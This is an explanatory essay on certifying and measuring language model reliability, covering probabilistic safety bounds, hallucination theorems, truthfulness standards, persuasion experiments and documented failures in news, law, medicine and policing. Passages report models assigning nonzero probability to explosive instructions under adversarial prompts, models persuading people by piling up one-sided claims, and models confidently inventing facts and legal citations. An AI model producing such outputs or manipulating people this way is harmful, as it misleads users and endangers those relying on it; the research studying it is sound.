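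Answer length is another obstacle. Thirty-two tokens are roughly two dozen words, about enough for the two-sentence answer on paracetamol and liver disease but not for the several paragraphs that chatbots often write. The program treats an answer as complete when it reaches the limit, so a certificate doesn't cover anything the model would have written after that. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows explosively with longer answers and leave the problem for later work.

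The difficulty is worse for reasoning models because their chains of reasoning are usually far too long to search. The researchers instead drew 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answers that could follow each chain. For one of the two models tested, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A proof about the answers that can follow one chain is therefore a poor guide to what the model will do the next time it gets the same prompt.

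### Rare answers and truncated trees

BEAVER explores the most probable answers first, so an unacceptable answer that appears one time in a million will almost always remain in the unresolved part. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for such answers. They use the same kind of tree but seek only a lower bound on the probability that the model produces something harmful. They don't need to explore the whole tree, because the harmful answers found in any part of it already give a valid lower bound.

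To find these answers quickly, they use the model's internal activity. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to a prompt, average the activity over each group, and take the difference between the averages as the direction of harm. The search then favours partial answers whose activity points in this direction and which are also fairly probable. Nobody has proved that the direction represents harm. If it doesn't, the search finds fewer of these answers and the bound is lower, but still true.

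In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for the ingredients of an explosive. Sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answer, so its lower bound on the probability of one was zero. With the same budget, the guided search proved that the probability was at least 4.25 × 10⁻⁷ at the standard sampling setting. At that setting, a service that received this prompt a hundred million times would therefore give at least about 40 harmful answers on average.

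A small lower bound is no evidence that the model is safe, because the true probability could be far higher. In the same experiment, sampling gave a 95 per cent confidence upper limit of 0.052, more than 100,000 times the lower bound. Some of the other bounds are too small to matter in practice. For a similar question put to Microsoft's Phi-4, the search proved a probability of at least 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about one in 44 trillion.

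Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the guided search and tried it on 50 prompts from each of two tasks. With roughly comparable effort, it certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did. On toxic text with Gemma-3-12B, for example, it certified 20 prompts and BEAVER certified 47. This result comes from a competitor, but it is plausible because the comparison counted prompts where bad outputs had a total probability above one tenth, and the guided search is designed for much rarer events. The two methods are therefore better seen as complementary.

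Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful. This makes sense for dangerous instructions but not for factual claims. An answer that begins "Some websites say that 40 grams is safe" may continue with a warning that this would be fatal. An oracle for medical advice would have to judge the complete answer, as the basic version of BEAVER does, so the search could no longer save time by stopping at the first bad phrase.

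*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) had earlier applied an established formal verification tool to the same problem. The method turns the possible continuations of a text into a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each step from one to another. A model checker then computes the probability that the text satisfies a property written in PCTL, a logic for statements about random processes over time. PCTL can express conditions such as "at some point the text leans towards men" or "the text is readable at every step", whereas BEAVER computes only the probability that the oracle accepts the answer.

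Gross and colleagues keep the chain small by following only the most probable tokens at each step, until their combined probability reaches a chosen share or their number reaches a limit. All other tokens lead to a state where the text stops. Even so, the chain for five tokens of text from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B had about 260,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability that the model continued "The player won because" with male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms.

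These figures are exact for the shortened process but not for the full model. With a share of 0.8 at each of five steps, the chain may retain as little as 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of the probability, and less if the limit on the number of tokens applies first. One readability test used a share of 0.6 over ten tokens, which could retain as little as 0.6 per cent. A result of zero therefore means only that the behaviour does not occur among the continuations the tool followed. BEAVER also leaves out improbable tokens, but it adds their probability to the upper bound, so its interval remains valid for the full model.

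### What the guarantees depend on

A certificate from any of these methods applies only to the model weights that the researchers ran, and running the check requires the probability of each token. A hospital that rents its model may therefore have to rely on the provider to run the check before each release. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish certified rates of risky prompts with a model, so that users who can download it can repeat the calculation.

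Even with fixed weights, the results vary slightly. When the researchers verified Qwen3-4B twice with identical settings, between 3 and 6 of 300 prompts changed category because the software serving the model did not return exactly the same probabilities each time. The proof of soundness assumes that those probabilities are fixed, just as the proof of seL4 assumes that the hardware works as described.

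The method of choosing tokens matters much more. The main results are for a model that samples from its full range of tokens, but operators often restrict the choice to the more probable ones. Under one such setting, the number of undecided code prompts for Qwen3-4B fell from 144 to 9, and most of them turned out to be safe. If the model always takes the most probable token, it has only one possible answer to each prompt. The verifier can generate that answer and check it with the oracle, so no prompt stays undecided. An operator who fixes these settings can obtain much stronger guarantees, but they no longer hold if anyone changes the settings, as any user of a downloaded model can.

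Each certificate also covers only one exact prompt. To generalise, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts per task at random from collections of 4,096 to 10,000 and used a standard confidence interval. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that, for every model, at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the collection about email addresses are risky. The collections consist of requests combined with hostile instructions, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. A hospital would need a collection that resembles what its nurses type, and even then the sample might miss a rare phrase that triggers bad behaviour, including one that somebody planted deliberately.

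Dependence on the oracle is the most serious limitation for a system that gives information. Detoxify is a neural network that nobody has proved correct, and its results depend on the cut-off score at which a text counts as toxic. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising this cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201. Both numbers are sound relative to their own oracle. Simple word lists have different faults. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, a word list counted an answer to a question about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi as harmful as soon as the answer named Scapy, a general-purpose tool for working with network traffic.

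Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary tests of language models rely on the same oracles, so an unreliable oracle would undermine those as well. They are right that this is no reason to prefer ordinary tests. But a hospital that wants to know whether answers are true cannot read this off the certificate. Let L be the certified lower bound on the probability that the oracle accepts the answer, and let w be the probability that the model gives a false answer that the oracle wrongly accepts. Then:

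P(the answer is true) ≥ L − w.

If L is 0.95 and w is 0.10, the hospital can be sure only that at least 85 per cent of answers are true. The verifier computes L but cannot measure w. Someone has to estimate w by comparing the oracle's verdicts with the facts, and that estimate is not a proof.

For the prompt in the worked example, w is zero if the table is right, because the oracle only compares a number and a unit with a row of the table. The oracle also rejects "3 g", which might be good advice for a patient with liver disease. If ordinary code can mark the answer to a question this way, the lookup program can already answer the question. A language model is worth having for its fuller answers, and to check those the hospital would need an oracle that can recognise a true sentence.

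## Can truthfulness be written as a formal requirement?

An oracle that recognises true sentences would need a definition of truth to work from. The requirement itself is easy to write down. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards governing what AI systems say, put it in one line:

Φ: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that stays silent satisfies Φ, so the requirement already permits abstention, a refusal to answer when the system cannot be reliable enough. The hard part is formalizing "S is true". Evans and colleagues adopt a minimal account on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This definition is hard to dispute, but it doesn't give a verifier a procedure that takes a sentence and returns a verdict. Four problems stand in the way of such a procedure.

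### Four obstacles

No machine-readable record contains all the facts. A reporter might ask a chatbot how a councillor voted at a planning meeting in 2011, when the only evidence is paper minutes in a filing cabinet. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that "nobody has full knowledge of what's true" and conclude that any mechanism for judging statements will make errors.

Facts also change. If a lawyer asks whether a precedent still stands, "yes" may be true in the morning and false by the afternoon if an appeal court overrules it in between. Φ would have to include a time, and somebody would have to decide whether that is when the model answers or when the lawyer relies on the answer.

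Economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs. If a minister's adviser asks the system this question, whoever enters a verdict in the record settles the dispute for the adviser and every other user. Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture such a mechanism and use it for propaganda or censorship. Making the system abstain on contested questions doesn't remove the problem, because somebody must then decide which questions are contested.

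Finally, true sentences can mislead. A patient asks a chatbot about a new heart drug, and it replies that the drug cut heart attacks by a third in its main trial but leaves out that just as many patients died with the drug as without it. Evans and colleagues call a system narrowly truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods. A broadly truthful system also avoids misleading people with true statements and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They would prefer broad truthfulness but base their standards on the narrow kind because they consider the broad kind too vague to specify precisely.

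### Why models that predict text state falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) sets aside most of these obstacles by assuming a world that never changes, where every statement is plainly true or false and the training texts contain no errors. It proves that even in such a world, a model that predicts text well will hallucinate, meaning it will present false statements as fact.

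The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. The paper's example is a sentence about who ate which sandwich, where, when and why. The proof also concerns calibrated models, whose probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain.

The argument starts with an estimate of what share of the facts in future texts will be missing from the training texts. A method that goes back to Alan Turing bases this estimate on the facts that have appeared exactly once so far. If they make up 20 per cent of the sample, about 20 per cent of the facts still to come will be new. A calibrated model has to assign at least roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more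 of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Let M be the share of facts that appear exactly once, F the number of facts, H the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind, and n the number of training documents. In the simplest version of the result, with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n.

For a perfectly calibrated model with M = 0.2, a million falsehoods for every fact, and a million documents, the rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19 per cent.

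This version assumes that, given the training texts, no unseen statement is more likely than any other. *Innovation* (2026) points out that under a weaker form of this assumption, the error term grows with the number of documents until the bound becomes vacuous. The result also doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, such as sums, or to facts that appear many times. The maximum dose of paracetamol is on many web pages, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the dose assistant to get it wrong. A drug interaction described in a single case report is closer to the facts the theorem covers.

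Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the argument by comparing two tasks, writing statements and marking them. In the marking test, half of the statements are true ones drawn from the same source as the training texts, and half are false ones chosen at random. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If err_iiv is the share of the test that the model marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err is the probability that a statement it writes is false, then:

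err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the share of real text that scores above 1/|E| and the share of the model's own output that does. If the last two terms are small, a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in marking.

Suppose the model accepts a share a of the false statements and rejects a share r of the true ones. Each kind makes up half of the test, so err_iiv = (a + r)/2. The model accepts a·|E| falsehoods, each with a probability above 1/|E|, so it writes one of them with a probability of at least a. The true statements that it rejects make up a share r of real text, so it must write statements that it rejects with a probability of at least r − δ. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest must be false.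 Adding the probabilities of accepted and rejected falsehoods gives at least a + r − |V|/|E| − δ, which is the bound.

A question about someone's birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model accepts 10 per cent of the false statements and rejects 20 per cent of the true ones, err_iiv is the average of the two rates, 0.15. If δ is 0.01, at least 28 per cent of the statements the model writes are false.

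Kalai and colleagues also extend the earlier result to models that can answer questions or decline to. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model to hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthdays. The 2023 formula gives no useful bound here, because with only 364 falsehoods per fact the term 300·F/H is 0.82.

### How abstention escapes the bound

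These theorems are about base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. Anyone can build a system that never hallucinates from a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. The hospital's lookup program is such a system. It doesn't contradict the inequality, because its output is so unlike the training text that δ is large.

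*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger claim, made by Xu and colleagues in 2024, that no language model can agree with a computable truth function on every input. The lookup program is an exception to this claim too, as long as "I don't know" doesn't count as a hallucination.

Developers train base models further before release, and could in principle teach them to abstain. Yet in May 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is always the best strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks they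 examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and abstaining scores 0. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80 per cent sure would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average and should abstain, whereas one that is 95 per cent sure would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and should answer.

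The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that current grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, and it would take experiments to find out how much hallucination different grading would remove. Their scheme also treats all errors alike, so it penalizes a wrong birthday as much as a tenfold overdose. It also depends on the model's confidence being accurate, which is why statistical abstention methods set the threshold using questions with known answers.

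### A system that never makes a false claim

If abstaining carries no penalty, a system can satisfy Φ by answering almost nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that a system that never makes a false claim must leave unanswered some questions that people can answer.

In one set of formal definitions, a system is safe if it answers every question either correctly or not at all. Trust is the assumption that the system is safe, which is narrower than a person's readiness to rely on it. A system counts as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) only if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A theorem based on these definitions shows that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

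The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Let A be a system that reads a program and reports whether it is "well-behaved", meaning that it always stops. A may also answer "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always gives an answer, and always the same one for the same program. Now consider this program, called G, which consults A about itself:

```
program G:
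    if A(G) = "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If A answered "well-behaved", G would loop forever and the answer would be false. If A is safe, it therefore never gives that answer, so G always stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can thus prove that G is well-behaved, but A cannot give that answer. A cannot answer "not well-behaved" either, because that would be false, so it can only answer "don't know".

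Upgrading A to a new system A′ that handles G doesn't help, because someone can write a new program that consults A′. Tolerating some error doesn't help either, since Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for systems whose stated probabilities may be off by up to 0.25. For any such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, yet the system always abstains on it.

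This has little bearing on a nurse's question about paracetamol, because the answer doesn't depend on what the dose assistant says, whereas G does the opposite of whatever A predicts. The theorem guarantees only that some unanswerable questions exist, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a safe system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A hospital also doesn't need a system that can solve every problem people can. The lookup program is safe, and the hospital can trust it, because it attempts so little.

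### True sentences and fair influence

Even a perfect procedure for deciding whether a sentence is true would not remove the fourth obstacle, misleading selection. Experiments on political persuasion show how much a model can persuade people by piling up claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models were instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, either using one of eight strategies or simply being as persuasive as possible. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

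The most effective strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites similar findings from experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland.

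The researchers then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings largely agreed with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when GPT-4o was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions.

The evidence suggests that the false claims did not cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that more false claims meant more persuasion. Inaccuracy therefore looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. A filter that made the model replace every false claim with a true one might leave most of its influence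 intact.

A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 people talked to either a newer language model or a human persuader. The models out-persuaded every group of humans, including 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions), by 4.6 percentage points. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

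Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

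These are correlations between a small number of groups, and the participants were paid volunteers. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later. Both studies tested models that were instructed to persuade. A hospital would not give its dose assistant such instructions, but a drug company might give them to a chatbot that answers patients' questions.

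A model that gave 37 true claims, all on one side of an issue, would satisfy Φ. To exclude this, Φ would need a clause about which facts to include, for example that the answer must contain every fact that would change a reasonable reader's mind. Someone would then have to list those facts for each question, and on political issues the two sides would list different ones.

### Requirements that can be stated

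Engineers can write more precise requirements if they ask for something weaker than truth. One option is to require that every claim in an answer follow from a particular edition of a named document. Checking the answer then doesn't take a complete record of the facts, and the edition fixes the date. On a contested question, the system can report what the document concludes without endorsing it. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no statistical reason for models to make claims that don't follow from the document, because if a program can check an answer against the text, it can filter out the answers that fail.

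An answer that follows from its source can still repeat the source's mistakes, just as the lookup program would repeat a clerk's typing error. It can also omit the source's most important warning. Unless the wording is very restricted, deciding whether a sentence follows from a page of prose takes judgement, so the checker would itself be an oracle that somebody has to test.

Requiring answers to agree with a fixed rulebook comes closer to a formal Φ. Let R be a set of rules in a logical language and f the facts that the user supplies. The system may answer "yes" only if "yes" follows from R and f, may answer "no" only if "no" follows, and must otherwise abstain. Suppose an employer grants parental leave to employees with at least 12 months' service. An employee who says she has worked there for 14 months gets a "yes". Someone who says he has worked there for 14 months, but not whether he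 is an employee or a contractor, gets no answer until he specifies which. This requirement is precise, and tools exist that check answers against such rulebooks. It suits tax thresholds and eligibility rules better than clinical advice, and it is hard to apply when a rule contains a word such as "reasonable".

Evans and colleagues propose a standard for statements that no source or rulebook covers. A system should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and how much certainty the field demands. Recommending 40 grams of paracetamol would be negligent if the dose assistant had been given the correct row of the table. Repeating an error from a manufacturer's leaflet that no other source contradicted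 would probably not be.

The judge would ignore why the system made the statement. Evans and colleagues considered requiring honesty instead, meaning that a system states only what it believes. But nobody can reliably tell what an arbitrary AI system believes. An honesty rule could also backfire, because training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood may produce a system that believes the falsehood.

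The negligence standard handles some of the obstacles better than Φ does. It doesn't require a complete record, it takes into account what the system could have known at the time, and it can become stricter as AI improves. For contested questions, Evans and colleagues want rules that catch egregious untruths and leave room for reasonable disagreement. The standard doesn't cover misleading selection, because it applies to one statement at a time.

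Avoiding negligent falsehoods is also a standard for people to apply, as a court applies the standard of reasonable care, rather than a formula a verifier could check. People would have to set a threshold for "unacceptably likely" in each field, and compare a system with others of its day to judge what it "could feasibly have recognised". Evans and colleagues suggest that one kind of institution could rule on disputed statements and another could certify systems before release. A certifier could examine only a sample of a system's answers, so its certificate would rest on an estimated rate of negligent falsehoods.

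## How often do language models fail in news, law, medicine and public administration?

Published error rates for language models are hard to compare across fields because they count different things. Journalists who grade news answers count missing sources as well as false statements, legal researchers count citations that don't support the text, and doctors count advice that could harm a patient. None of these rates exactly measures how often models produce negligent falsehoods, which is the rate a certifier would need.

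### News

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the largest test of news answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Professional journalists marked nearly 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorialising, and whether they gave a non-expert enough context to avoid being misled (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ["How artificial intelligence distorts the news"]).

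The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, affected 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 per cent. Since these two figures add up to 51, which is 6 more than 45, at least 6 per cent of the answers must have had both faults. More than half of the answers with a significant problem had no major inaccuracy, so the 45 per cent is not the share of false answers. It is closer to a failure rate for what Evans and colleagues call broad truthfulness, and the 20 per cent is closer to one for narrow truthfulness.

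The rate also differed widely between products. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to the study's announcement as reposted by Library Learning Space. If the journalists marked equal numbers of answers from each assistant, the other three averaged about 35 per cent.

The journalists who marked the answers had a stake in the results, because broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. EBU (2025) also used the results to press regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. But journalists are well placed to recognise a distorted news story, and teams in many countries found similar problems.

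The BBC had published a smaller British study in February 2025, in which nearly half of the answers contained errors. The BBC's own results improved somewhat in the second round, but the error rate stayed high. In January 2026 the research body Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa presented a Polish replication, whose results Markowska describes as similar to those from other countries. The EBU still relies on its 2025 figures, which Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeats in its account of a United Nations side event in July. Those figures describe assistants whose developers have since released newer models, so they are weak evidence about what a user would get today. Meanwhile, the share of people who use AI chatbots for news rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's annual survey.

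An error rate of zero is the wrong standard of comparison for a news assistant, because newspapers make mistakes too. Scott Maier's *Accuracy Matters* (2005) asked people who had been sources for local stories in 14 American newspapers to check those stories, and they found errors in 61 per cent. That figure includes minor slips and complaints about emphasis, so it doesn't show that reporters are less accurate than chatbots.

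### Law

Courts publish their judgments, so anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists. Sellers of legal research software tried to use this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds. Some advertised the results as free of hallucinations.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that promise in *Hallucination-Free?*. They put 202 questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4 without a legal database. Some questions were ordinary research queries and others contained a false premise, such as a judge's dissent in a case where the judge had not dissented. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, Westlaw's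 AI-Assisted Research on about 33 per cent, and GPT-4 on about 43 per cent. Retrieval therefore made hallucinations less common, but the tools were still less reliable than their sellers had promised.

The team ran these tests in 2024 and chose hard questions on purpose, so the rates are neither current nor typical of a lawyer's everyday work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives 17 to 33 per cent as the rate at which retrieval-based legal systems hallucinate, but a 2024 test of three products can't support such a general claim.

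In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, published a comparison of ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and lawyers on about 200 legal research questions. The AI tools scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. The scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so a score of 78 per cent doesn't mean a hallucination rate of 22 per cent. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part. Even so, the lawyers' slightly lower score weakens the case for refusing such tools just because they make mistakes.

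Some of the mistakes reach the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of legal decisions where someone relied on material that an AI system invented, usually citations of non-existent judgments. An early and famous entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT.

The database of AI hallucinations in legal filings listed 121 cases when beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* first drew attention to it. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December 2025, with about 90 per cent of the decisions written that year. The total was 1,545 in early June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States, according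 to the legal technology vendor Vaquill.

The database has grown at a fairly steady pace in 2026, by about 5.3 cases a day between the end of December and early June and about 5.0 a day between then and October. The average for 2025 was under two a day. Charlotin adds some decisions long after the judges wrote them, so the daily figures are only a rough guide to when people filed the citations.

The count also doesn't measure how often lawyers' AI tools invent cases, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated research. It would rise if more people used chatbots or if judges checked citations more carefully, even if the models were improving. It omits every invented citation that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. It covers filings by both lawyers and people who represent themselves. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society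 narrowed the American entries to lawyers and warned that her sample was incomplete and had become outdated almost immediately.

The database does establish that a warning isn't enough. *Mata v. Avianca* made headlines around the world in 2023, and a judge can expose an invented case in minutes, yet three years later courts were still finding several a day.

### Medicine

In medicine, a model can be far more accurate by itself than people are when they use it. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models by themselves almost always named a relevant condition, but only about a third of the people who consulted them did.

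The same experiment also tested advice about urgency, and the models did much worse at this. On their own, they chose the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, in 56.3 per cent of cases on average. People using the models chose it in fewer than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. A model that can name the illness may therefore still give the wrong advice about how quickly to get potentially life-saving help.

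In two conversations, participants used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The averages count the second conversation as one wrong answer, the same as sending someone with a cold to the doctor.

Doctors have also struggled to benefit from a model's accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference works alone or those works plus GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The cases were tidy written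 summaries, whereas real patients often leave things out, so the result may not mean that doctors should defer to the model more often.

Goh and colleagues scored the quality of diagnostic reasoning, whereas *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harm the advice could do. The study used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, by how appropriate or harmful each would be. The researchers then collected recommendations from 31 language models. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, made up 76.6 per cent of the errors.

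The best models nevertheless scored an average of 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than generalist doctors who answered the same cases. This is a reason to take the models seriously as advisers, and it weakens the argument that a hospital should reject any system with a measurable rate of dangerous errors. But it is not evidence that a patient would be safer with a model than with a doctor, since a doctor seeing a patient in person can examine them and ask further questions.

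### Public administration

Officials use language models for briefings, summaries and research, but rarely publish how often the results are wrong. One British case is unusually well documented because an inspectorate, a parliamentary committee and a police watchdog all examined it. It shows how a false statement can pass through an organisation, although a single case cannot establish an error rate.

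The football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which advises on the conditions for large sporting events, followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised that Maccabi's supporters should get no tickets. The decision caused a national controversy, and the government asked for a review of the risks. The group met again on 24 October to consider them, using a written police report.

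The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, traces the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on language models. A police interviewee told inspectors that this was the source and called the error "an AI hallucination".

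Copilot probably contributed more than the West Ham match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports confidential evidence that a Copilot query also produced some of the key claims about disorder in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in November 2024. The committee does not identify each of these claims. Outsiders also cannot see what the user typed, so they cannot tell whether Copilot produced the West Ham match unprompted or in answer to a question that assumed one.

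The inspectors compared the police report with Dutch official documents and with what Dutch commanders told them. Some of its claims fared as follows:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| 5,000 officers were deployed in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 |
| Maccabi supporters threw members of the public into the river | The only person thrown into a canal was a Maccabi supporter, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
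| Maccabi supporters seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mention one alleged assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

People made at least some of these errors without AI. The chief constable at the time, Craig Guildford, later admitted that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned that number to the British police, but about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police assessment, meaning that officers gave too much weight to material that fitted their expectations of Maccabi's supporters. That bias also made them less likely to catch a false statement from Copilot.

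The hallucinated match cannot have caused the original decision to impose the ban, because it first appeared in the written report eight days later. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing on 16 October did not contain the report's inaccuracies. But on 10 October a police commander had sent the group's chair a letter with several false or exaggerated claims about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. Cooke adds that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. So AI-generated material may have had some influence on the first decision, though the police had other grounds for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham intended to arm themselves.

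The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, gave the written report a larger role in August 2026, describing it as the briefing that "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That description fits the group's decision of 16 October less well than its reconsideration on 24 October, when its chair intended to rely on the report for a completely fresh assessment.

Several people could have stopped the false match. The force has an intelligence structure for validating information, but some of the report had not gone through it, and the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. In Cooke's view, this is why the force failed to validate everything it relied on. The report then went to the advisory group, which included people from outside the police. The committee criticised the group for failing to challenge the evidence, given that the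 events in Amsterdam were on public record.

Questions from outsiders exposed the errors. *The Sunday Times* obtained the police report and put some of its claims to the Dutch police, who did not recognise them. On 1 December, Members of Parliament asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He attributed the error to "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence, but noted that others in the force knew by 6 January, and criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

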